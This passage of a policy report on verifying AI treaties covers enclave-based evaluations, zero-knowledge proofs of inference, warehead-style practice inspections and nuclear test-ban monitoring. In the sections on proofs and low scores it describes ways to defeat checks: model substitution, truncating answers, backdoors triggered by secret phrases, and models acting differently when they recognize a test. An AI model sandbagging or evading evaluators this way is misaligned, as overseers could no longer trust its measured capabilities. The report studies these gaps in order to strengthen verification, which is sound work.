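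Both sides may want to keep some of their code private, because the software that runs a frontier model and the verifier's scoring method are often trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do basic calculations and cannot send anything out of the enclave. This prevents hidden code from leaking the verifier's questions, but a prover could still distort the score by using ordinary arithmetic to weaken its model's answers, for example by blending in those of a worse model.

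### The OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic demonstration

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, in place of AISI's private test. The enclave combined an Nvidia H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

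A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and the data. Staff on both sides then read and approved the code without seeing the real versions, and only the researcher who started the test received the result. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, with only 71 seconds spent waiting for the computers. The participants were testing whether two organizations could agree on a joint computation. Nobody tried to steal the weights, leak the questions or fake the attestation, so this was a level 1 demonstration. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the central milestone because neither organization was protecting a real secret.

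Harack writes that the same approach "could be applied at scale today," but five rows of data are weak evidence for that claim. The team behind the pilot listed large groups of enclaves as future work, partly because the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information.

### Google's test with real secrets

Two years later, Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the work in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.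 According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

This is a real advance on the 2024 pilot, but *Double Blind Evals* reports several gaps. Google's software for running Gemini had proprietary parts that the engineers could not replace in time, so AVERI accepted the setup without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's attestation, so Google supplied the model, the cloud and the attestation service. That may be good enough for an evaluator Google invited, but under a treaty it would come close to letting the prover certify itself.

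The report describes no attempt to break the system, but an audit of a similar service suggests what a determined attacker might find. WhatsApp uses enclaves with AMD processors and Nvidia chips to run AI features on private messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the service and found 28 problems, including eight that an attacker could have used to get around the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

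Even a flawless program depends on the hardware it runs on. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude against them. They trust Intel and AMD with the lowest layers of software, which nobody outside can rebuild, and point out that every customer gets the same version, so a cloud provider can't target one victim. This reassures a company more than it would reassure China, because the US government might be able to order an American chipmaker to sign a special version. The United States would worry about an enclave in China, where technicians could attack the chip physically. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal for safety tests in enclaves, also depends on trusting the hardware makers. Harack considers current enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but thinks it "might be foolhardy to bet against"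 a great power that tried hard to break one.

The host can also turn the enclave off. A state that expected its model to fail a test could cut the power and blame a fault, so the treaty would need a rule for interrupted tests.

### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. The prover commits to the weights, receives a question, and returns the model's answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Researchers developed these proofs mainly to protect customers. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worry that a provider could secretly use a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the proofs could also help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

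These proofs are possible because some calculations are much easier to check than to do. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If the prover claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the verifier can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying *A* by *B* the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while this test takes 300 million. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number *p*. If *C* contains an error, a random *r* will miss it with a probability of at most 1/*p*. The system Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable* uses a more elaborate related test, which works even though the verifier has only a fingerprint of the weights. The system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and draws its random numbers from a much larger set.

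Remainders create a loophole. For example, if *p* were 7, a check would accept 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 and 2 both leave a remainder of 2. A prover could use false equations like this to change the model's answer, so Sable also has to prove that none of the numbers in the calculation is big enough to wrap around.

The proofs also require whole numbers, while AI chips usually work with rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model to a whole-number version and use that version for real work too. When Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. The two versions may be about equally capable, but testing under a treaty would have to cover the one the state uses.

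### How long the proofs take

Proofs of inference improved a lot in 2026. In September, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported that a proof covering 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, which has less than a billion parameters, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. In November, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of a model about 40 times larger in 92.5 seconds on one AI chip. The same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only about 16 billion parameters per token. The zkLLM figure in the table comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and most of the others come from Solberg.

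| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

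A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Liang and colleagues' figures for proving a model's test score imply a thousandfold overhead, far higher than either.

At this speed, proofs are practical for tests. Proving the results of a danger test with 1,000 questions of 4,096 tokens each would take Sable about 26 hours on one chip and cost about $64 at Solberg's prices. Proving everything that 100,000 chips do would take up to 5 million more chips, but the verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 5% to the computing bill.

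Longer tasks are harder to check. The longest text in Sable's tests was 16,384 tokens, and generating the proof used three-quarters of the chip's memory. The most worrying abilities, such as hacking into a network, may show up only when a model works for hours with other software, and transcripts of those sessions can be far longer than 16,384 tokens.

Faster methods can also leak a model's weights. Sable is not a zero-knowledge system, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs, or 19 tests of 1,000 questions each, would reveal the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, which opens up a small sample of the calculation instead of proving all of it. The prover commits to its work in 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checks the sample in about 12. But each check reveals some of the weights, so this method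 suits open models better than secret ones.

None of these proofs hides the verifier's questions, because the prover has to read a question to run its model on it. If the prover has already committed to the weights, it can't change that model after seeing the questions. But the verifier can't safely reuse them, and it reveals any dangerous knowledge they contain to a rival. An enclave protects both the questions and the weights, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

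### A valid proof about the wrong model

A state could commit to a weak model, prove that the model fails every question about biological weapons, and use a stronger model for its real work. Every proof would still be valid, because a proof shows only that the committed weights produced a certain answer, not that anyone uses those weights for anything else.

Commercial customers have some protection against this kind of substitution, because they receive the real answers and can demand a proof for each. Under a treaty, the people using the secret model may be the prover's own officials, who have no reason to complain. The verifier would therefore have to pick answers at random from its own record, such as the fingerprints from a network tap, and demand a proof or a rerun showing that they came from the tested model.

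FlashProve normally checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. It can check a whole reply by a looser standard, but Solberg points out that a reply the provider has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. A customer would probably notice, but in a danger test the prover could stop each answer just before the dangerous part and get a lower score. Sable also proves where the answer should end. Kimpson and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Gong and colleagues that an empty stand-in for a model can pass some zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation.

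### What a low score means

Even if the right model was tested and the proof is valid, a low score is weak evidence of safety, because the test may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. Better instructions, more computing time or access to other software can make the same weights much more capable without changing their fingerprint. A little extra training can also restore an ability that the developer had suppressed. That would change the fingerprint, but the verifier would detect this only if it was also checking the model in use.

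Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. A state could also deliberately train its model to fail questions about weapons unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The verifier would then underestimate what the model knows about weapons, even if the test questions were secret and the proof was valid.

The prover also chooses which model to submit. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. A state whose models are being tested for dangerous capabilities would want to submit the version that scores lowest.

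Enclaves may help with some of this. Harack notes that developers usually let outside evaluators only send prompts and read answers, and that an enclave could safely allow deeper access. For example, the verifier could train the model a little further inside the enclave to see whether a hidden ability returns, or examine its internal calculations. Such tests would make it harder to hide an ability, but nobody can yet promise that they would find every one. Under a treaty, a high score should therefore be a reason to act, and a low score should allow the developer to continue only until the next test.

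### Hiding a substitution for the verifier to find

A trial rigorous enough for a treaty would need hardware that both states had helped to build. They could choose the chips at random from a larger batch, and each could take some of the rest apart in its own laboratory. Both would need to be able to rebuild all the software that runs on the chips and get identical files, and neither should be able to control the service that checks the attestation. The model would have to be large enough to need many chips, since Google's pilot used only one. Each side's experts would then take possession of the machine and spend months attacking the system.

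The prover should also secretly swap the model in some of the trial's sessions, for example in 20 out of 40. It might use a smaller model in some of these and a retrained one in others, or serve the tested model to inspectors and a different one to everyone else. If the verifier caught all 20 swaps, it could be 95% confident of catching at least 86% of similar swaps in future. The 20 sessions without a swap would show how often the verifier made false accusations.

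A separate round should test whether the verifier's questions can reveal hidden abilities. The prover's engineers would give some of the models a harmless but measurable ability, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The verifier would know that some models had a hidden ability, but not which ones or what it was. If it could not find the puzzle-solving ability, it should not expect to find a hidden ability to design weapons.

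## Practice inspections, from warheads to data centers

Most of the methods described so far need people on site at some point to count chips, attach sensors or guard the computers that both sides trust. Nobody has much experience doing this in a data center, but since the 1960s governments have been practicing the similar job of confirming that another state has taken apart a nuclear warhead.

An inspector has to know that a warhead is real, because otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. Opening it or measuring it closely could confirm this, but would also show the inspector how to build one. No state will allow a rival to do that, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others get the bomb. A state with a secret AI model has much the same problem.

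### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

The United States ran the first large practice inspection, Field Test FT-34, in 1967. At the time, it was offering to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000, with both countries destroying weapons to get the material. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how teams of two or four inspectors, nearly all active-duty military officers, followed 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through four government plants and had to identify the real ones.

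The inspections had four levels of access, and the organizers built different fakes to be exposed at different levels. One was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in the wrong place, which a Geiger counter should have revealed. Another was a modified missile warhead that the organizers expected to fool everyone. Classification specialists followed the inspectors and counted the secrets exposed.

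| What inspectors could do | Fakes spotted | Real weapons recognized | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 3% | 85% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 40% | 90% | 41 |
| Also use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 53% | 92% | 60 |
| Also study X-rays | 62% | 95% | 112 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 49% at the lowest level to 81% at the highest. An inspector who called every weapon real would have scored 56%, better than the inspections at the lowest level, which still exposed 34 secrets. Some of these exposures were hard to foresee. The length of an antenna revealed the frequency of a bomb's radar fuze, and inspectors worked out the size of a weapon's nuclear core from its empty, unclassified shipping container.

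In a follow-up exercise on paper, teams given full details of the disassembly identified every weapon correctly. But experts who scored the information's value to a foreign state gave full access an average of 445 points, compared with 97 for the X-rays. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1967), which owned the plants, doubted that anyone could be positive a weapon was real "short of firing" it.

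The inspectors did worst in the laboratory, where they checked the uranium and plutonium from the weapons. The host's technicians secretly swapped samples or adjusted instruments in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of the 187, mostly because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake, and a final team of professional laboratory scientists caught none. The agency concluded that inspectors need a laboratory they completely control. This is a strong argument against letting a prover run the computers that check its own records.

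FT-34 is a level 2 test by the standards set out earlier, because the same people designed the inspection and the cheating. It is still the warhead exercise most useful for AI, because it measured both how often the cheating fooled inspectors and how much they learned beyond what they were allowed to know.

### A red light or a green one

An information barrier is meant to ease this trade-off by letting an instrument measure the secret while showing the inspector only the answer to an agreed question. The United Kingdom and Norway started to build one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains that their device records the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container. It shows a green light if the energies match the declared material and a red light if they don't, then deletes the data.

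Britain and Norway held a practice inspection in Norway in June 2009. To avoid spreading weapons knowledge, they swapped roles, so the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment, and handed out numbered notepads that they later checked. Such inspection, under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets, is called managed access. The inspectors searched the rooms for hidden radioactive material and sealed doors and containers with glitter set in glue. The glitter forms a random pattern that is hard to copy, so the inspectors could detect a replaced seal by comparing photographs.

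The light was green all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout. But they had no proof that it was the declared weapon to begin with. Specialists call this the *initialization problem*, and a commitment to a training record has the same weakness. The exercise also had practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times there were so few hosts that inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

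A second exercise, in December 2010, went much less smoothly. This time the British hosted it at their Atomic Weapons Establishment, with instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not work out where someone might divert material. The two countries were close allies with no reason to cheat each other, but a more guarded host was still enough to stop the inspectors from doing their job.

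### Why each side distrusts the box

The host fears that the information barrier hides a transmitter, and the inspector fears that it is rigged to give a false result. Monitoring devices on AI chips raise the same concerns. Either side could settle its own doubts by taking the barrier away and examining it, but the other side would then have reason to distrust it.

Designing the measuring device jointly helps because both sides know what should be inside it. The British and Norwegians each built a copy from the same design, using ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare and take the removed one away to study. After the measurement, they could examine every part except the one that had processed the secret data. The partners also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check.

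Random selection makes tampering risky. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered two or more, at least one of them will be among the nine. If it has altered only one, the inspector has a 10% chance of using that copy and a 90% chance of catching the change. The host can also examine some of the spares for a hidden transmitter. Random selection works only if taking a copy apart would reveal the change, and it doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design that both sides have missed.

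The 2009 exercise only simulated these checks on most of its equipment. In 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium in Scotland, but three years later they still called it a research tool. Proving to both sides that the equipment was genuine, and then guarding it, was elaborate and slow.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

An information barrier has to hold secret data briefly, so there is always a risk that the data will be stolen. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method that avoids this risk. The inspector starts with one warhead believed to be real, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host then has to show that the warhead due for dismantlement is identical to it.

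A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead to a set of detectors behind it. The number of neutrons that reach a given detector, *n*, would reveal something about the design. So before the test, the host secretly loads that detector with *N* − *n* counts, where *N* is a number both sides know. If the warhead is genuine, the final reading is

$$(N - n) + n = N$$

Every detector then shows about *N*, whatever the design. Neutron counts vary randomly, and this variation could also reveal *n*, so the host randomizes the loaded counts to prevent that. A fake would produce readings different from *N*.

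The host could try to load one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which goes behind the other. A host who cheats this way has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and less than a 0.1% chance of going undetected through ten rounds.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles, so there were no electronics to hack. The system could tell different arrangements apart, and when two arrangements matched, it didn't reveal their pattern. The method worked well in the laboratory, but it still depends on having one warhead that the inspector trusts.

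### More countries, and an inspection that failed

The next exercises tested whether inspectors from several countries could work together. In October 2017 the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden held LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) says they spent two years preparing. The exercise followed mock warheads from leaving active service to delivery for dismantlement, and inspectors also checked whether the site's declaration was complete. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the joint inspection body succeeded in the simulation. But the stated aims were to give people experience and develop procedures, so the result is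 little evidence of how often such a team would detect cheating. The same four countries later held an exercise with about 40 participants at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, according to the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority.

France and Germany organized the NuDiVe exercises at a research center in Jülich, Germany. After the first, in September 2019, *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck et al., 2020) concluded that states with and without nuclear weapons could carry out inspections as a group. The second, in April 2022, had better equipment, including a gamma-ray camera, an electronic seal, and a device that compared an object's radiation with an earlier recording. The inspectors had to confirm that no nuclear material went missing while the hosts dismantled a mock warhead, but they were unable to do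 so.

*Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a series of small mistakes. The procedure was to seal the container of nuclear material before moving it, but the hosts wrongly thought they needed a terminal in another room and proposed sealing the container there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their team leader, although nobody had searched that room for hiding places. Only one inspector was there when the hosts applied the seal. One of the two cameras froze for a few minutes, the seal's terminal broke down, and nobody had authenticated the replacement terminal.

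The hosts were sure that nothing had gone missing. If they were right, this was a false alarm against an honest state. The inspectors were still right to withhold approval, because nobody could show them what had happened to an open container. In a real dispute, each government would have had an explanation that suited it.

No treaty has used this kind of warhead confirmation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2017) wrote that no procedures were in place for verifying warhead dismantlement. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors counted the warheads on missiles but did not have to prove each one was real. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026, as Chatham House notes.

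Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, notes that the British government carried out its warhead cuts without any verification. The verification research also helped Labour leaders reassure party members who disliked nuclear weapons, though Plant doesn't think that was the only motive. Panda and McKeon similarly argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The exercises did produce written procedures, a list of things that go wrong, and people who have tried verification.

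### A practice inspection for a data center

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have held or announced a comparable exercise at a data center. Lucid's testbed comes closest, but it will test monitoring equipment, not visiting inspectors. A first trial could use a site with about 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. Teams from two friendly countries could take turns as inspectors and hosts, as Britain and Norway did.

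The host would first declare the site's layout and equipment. Krawec suggests a list of chips, other processors, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling, modeled on the inventories that states give the IAEA. She considers such a declaration hard to obtain soon because no international body has the power to demand it, but a pilot needs only a willing host.

Inspectors should check a data center's buildings before its chips. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a one-day practice inspection at a former air defense site in Switzerland to confirm that it held no nuclear weapons. According to Open Nuclear Network (2023), one of the organizers, the inspectors found buildings missing from the site diagram and disputed the labels on several others. At a data center, inspectors would look for power cables, cooling pipes or optical fibers leading to a room that is supposedly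 an office.

Next they would draw 300 of the 1,250 servers at random, count the chips in each, and have every chip sign a fresh number with its secret key. If 1% of the servers were fakes, they would have at least a 95% chance of finding one. The FT-34 inspectors averaged 25 minutes per weapon, and at that pace per server, ten pairs could finish in two working days. Another team would trace every cable that leaves the building and seal the unused ports, after testing the seals on those surfaces.

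Inspectors would watch the host's technicians install the power sensors and network taps, which would be chosen at random from a larger batch. Authenticated spares should be ready, because an improvised replacement can ruin the result.

Customer data complicates choosing which servers to inspect closely. The host will want to move its customers' work off a server before inspectors touch it, but that also gives it time to remove evidence. One solution is for both sides to choose the server at random together, after the host has committed to its activity records. The host then immediately disconnects that server and takes a fingerprint of its memory, using equipment that both sides have checked. A program both sides have agreed on examines the memory's contents and releases only a verdict. The first trial should involve only customers who volunteer.

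The British and Norwegian teams advised hosts to collect all the inspectors' requests before granting any, because answers that are harmless separately may reveal secrets when combined. At a data center, each rack's power use and network traffic might together reveal that a customer is about to launch a new model. The operator should have its own specialists record every secret exposed, since the FT-34 inspectors noticed only 56% of the classified information exposed to them.

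The trial also needs real cheating. A red team could plant 20 violations around the site, such as:

- servers full of dead chips with copied serial numbers
- an undeclared fiber behind a panel
- a sensor clamped to the wrong cable
- a training job that the records list as inference
- working chips in a storeroom

Neither the inspectors nor the ordinary staff would know how many violations had been planted or where. An umpire would keep the list and could stop anything dangerous. FT-34 took 43 person-years of work and NuDiVe 2022 took thousands of hours, so planting many violations in one visit takes much less work than running many visits. At least one visit should still contain no violations, to measure false alarms.

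Different teams should get different levels of access. One might only walk around and count equipment, while another also sees the power readings, and a third can demand reruns of declared work. The result would be a table like FT-34's, listing the violations found and the secrets exposed at each level. Two governments could negotiate using these results, which at present they would have to guess.

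### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a sealed warhead, a server can change its function in seconds, from answering customers to training a secret model. An inspector who confirms what a server is doing can't know what it will do a minute later. Visits can therefore establish what hardware is present and whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment, but that equipment has to track what the servers do between visits.

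Scale is the other difficulty. FT-34 involved 72 weapons, while a large data center may have 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. One team working at the FT-34 pace would need about two and a half years to inspect them all. Random sampling would remove much of this difficulty, because a sample of 300 would still be enough. Repairs would remain a problem, because technicians would keep breaking seals for legitimate reasons and inspectors would have to distinguish these cases from cheating.

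Data centers should be easier to inspect than warheads in one respect. A warhead's design is secret, but many AI chips are commercial products that an inspector can buy, take apart and compare with the ones on site. That makes the initialization problem much smaller for chips, though not for the models that run on them.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

Some outsiders already have far more access than any inspector had in these exercises. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November with METR and three other organizations.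 The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies chose whom to let in. The evaluators don't work for a rival government, so a company can show them things it would hide from a treaty inspector. Their access is therefore weak evidence of what China would let American inspectors see, or what the United States would let Chinese inspectors see. The evaluators could still help with a pilot. Because they already know a company's secrets but don't work for it, they would be well placed to act as umpires and keep count of what the visiting inspectors learned.

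## The nuclear test ban and the dispute over hidden explosions

A good practice inspection gives governments numbers, but they still have to decide whether those numbers are good enough. Negotiators of a nuclear test ban have faced this problem since 1958. Underground tests were the hardest to police because a small nuclear explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. Governments and scientists have argued about hidden tests ever since, with far more evidence than anyone yet has about AI.

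### The Geneva network of 1958

Alarm over radioactive fallout brought the United States and the Soviet Union to the table. In July 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

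A monitoring network has to detect a tremor and then identify its cause. To identify the cause, the scientists relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every distant seismometer should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some should first move down.

The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a network based on a British compromise, with 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 unexplained tremors a year that inspectors might have to visit. At each one they would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for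 a Nuclear Test Ban?*

Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist who opposed a ban, complained that the conference had not considered deliberate evasion. His complaint was fair, because the experts' result came from a single explosion that nobody had tried to hide, which makes it level 1 by the standards set out earlier.

### New data and the "big hole"

The five-kiloton figure lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States ran more underground tests, and in January its negotiators told the Soviets that the network's real limit was closer to 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, thought the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviets refused to discuss the data because the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified.

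Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, described a way to hide a test. An ordinary underground explosion melts and crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in a large cavity, the hot gas spreads over a much bigger wall and presses on it less hard. When the pressure is low enough, the rock responds elastically, which means that it flexes and springs back instead of breaking. It still sends out waves, but they are much weaker. This is called decoupling. Latter's rule for the highest safe pressure on the wall was

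$$P \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho g h$$

where ρ is the density of the rock, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the depth. In salt 900 meters down, the limit is roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure. A bomb twice as strong needs a cavity with twice the volume. Once the rock is responding elastically, enlarging the cavity further doesn't weaken the signal any more.

Latter calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. In late 1959 Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a test ban, presented the theory to the Soviets. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", since it implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it worked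 in practice.

### What the explosions showed

In 1959 and 1960, an American program called Project Cowboy set off chemical explosives in salt cavities. The signals shrank, but by less than the factor of 300 that Latter had predicted.

A nuclear test took longer because it needed a much bigger cavity. One plan was to spend a year and $3.2 million digging a hole for a 100-ton explosion, but by 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to dig. The cavity came instead from a nuclear explosion, the 5.3-kiloton Salmon test, which opened a space about 17 meters in radius in a Mississippi salt dome in October 1964. In December 1966 the United States exploded a 0.38-kiloton bomb called Sterling inside it. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US National Research Council study, estimates that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 72.

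The Soviet Union tried a much larger explosion in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The bomb yielded 8 to 10 kilotons, roughly twice what the cavity could fully muffle. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

| Year | Estimate or measurement | Reduction in signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Latter's theory | Up to 300 times |
| 1959 | Berkner panel | About 10 times |
| 1963 | Testimony to Congress by Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist | 200 times |
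| 1966 | Calculation just before Sterling | About 125 times |
| 1966 | Sterling, measured (0.38 kilotons) | About 72 times |
| 1976 | Azgir, measured (8–10 kilotons) | 12–15 times |

Decoupling therefore works, but the best result comes from a very small bomb. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling predicted a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times the measured value. The National Research Council also criticizes a popular misuse of Sterling, the claim that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a one-kiloton test. Nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton explosion, and today's international network would detect a one-kiloton test anyway.

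### Hiding everything else

A cheater also has to hide the digging, the radioactive gas and the people involved. Fully decoupling a five-kiloton explosion in salt takes a spherical cavity about 73 meters across, with a volume of about 200,000 cubic meters. The cheapest way to make one is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times that volume of fresh water, or some 570 Olympic swimming pools. The cheater then has to dispose of the brine secretly and keep the empty cavity from collapsing. No country is known to have exploded a nuclear bomb in a cavity made this way.

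Hard rock is more common than thick salt but harder to dig, and its cracks can let radioactive gas escape. The National Research Council's seismologists say that a cheater in hard rock could safely count on reducing the seismic signal by a factor of only 10 to 20, and should stay below half a kiloton. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies, which modern seismometers close to a test can record. For a ten-kiloton explosion, the calculated reduction falls from a factor of about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten cycles per second.

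The explosion may also be stronger than planned, since a country developing a new design can't be sure of its yield. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly released energy equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. Testing at Azgir showed how much muffling is lost when an explosion is too strong for its cavity.

These obstacles add up. If a cheater had, to use an invented figure, a 90% chance of getting past each of six independent obstacles, its chance of getting past all six would be 53%. A supporter of a ban would consider that a reckless gamble for a state that needs several tests, while an opponent would point out that the odds are better than even. The seismologists concluded in 2012 that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that worried the United States, but acknowledged that experts still held strong views on both sides.

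### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960, the United States proposed to ban underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which its experts equated with a yield of about 20 kilotons. It also wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the magnitude limit but not the number of inspections, and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests.

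The magnitude 4.75 limit had two advantages that nobody fully appreciated. It defined a violation by the seismic signal, so a muffled explosion that registered below 4.75 would not have broken it, and inspectors would not have had to prove that none had happened. It would also have restricted the Soviets far more than the Americans thought, because a magnitude of 4.75 at the main Soviet test site later turned out to mean about 2.5 kilotons.

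The talks stalled over inspections, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. Some of the technical doubts were also justified. In December 1961 American scientists set off a three-kiloton nuclear explosion called Gnome in New Mexico, and seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometers when it was about 350 meters. Because of that estimate, the explosion would have counted as an earthquake under rules the Soviets had proposed.

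More encouragingly, Vela, a US research program that grew out of the Berkner panel, found that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, not the 600 that experts had assumed. The United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, it was asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three. The two sides also discussed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory. Again, the Americans wanted at least seven and the Soviets would accept three.

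Daley stresses that no technical expert had derived either number of inspections. American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. If there were 15 and three of them were secret tests, seven random inspections would have an 88% chance of visiting at least one test, and three inspections would have a 52% chance. A government would still have to judge whether 52% is enough to deter a rival, and whether four more inspections are worth the risk of espionage.

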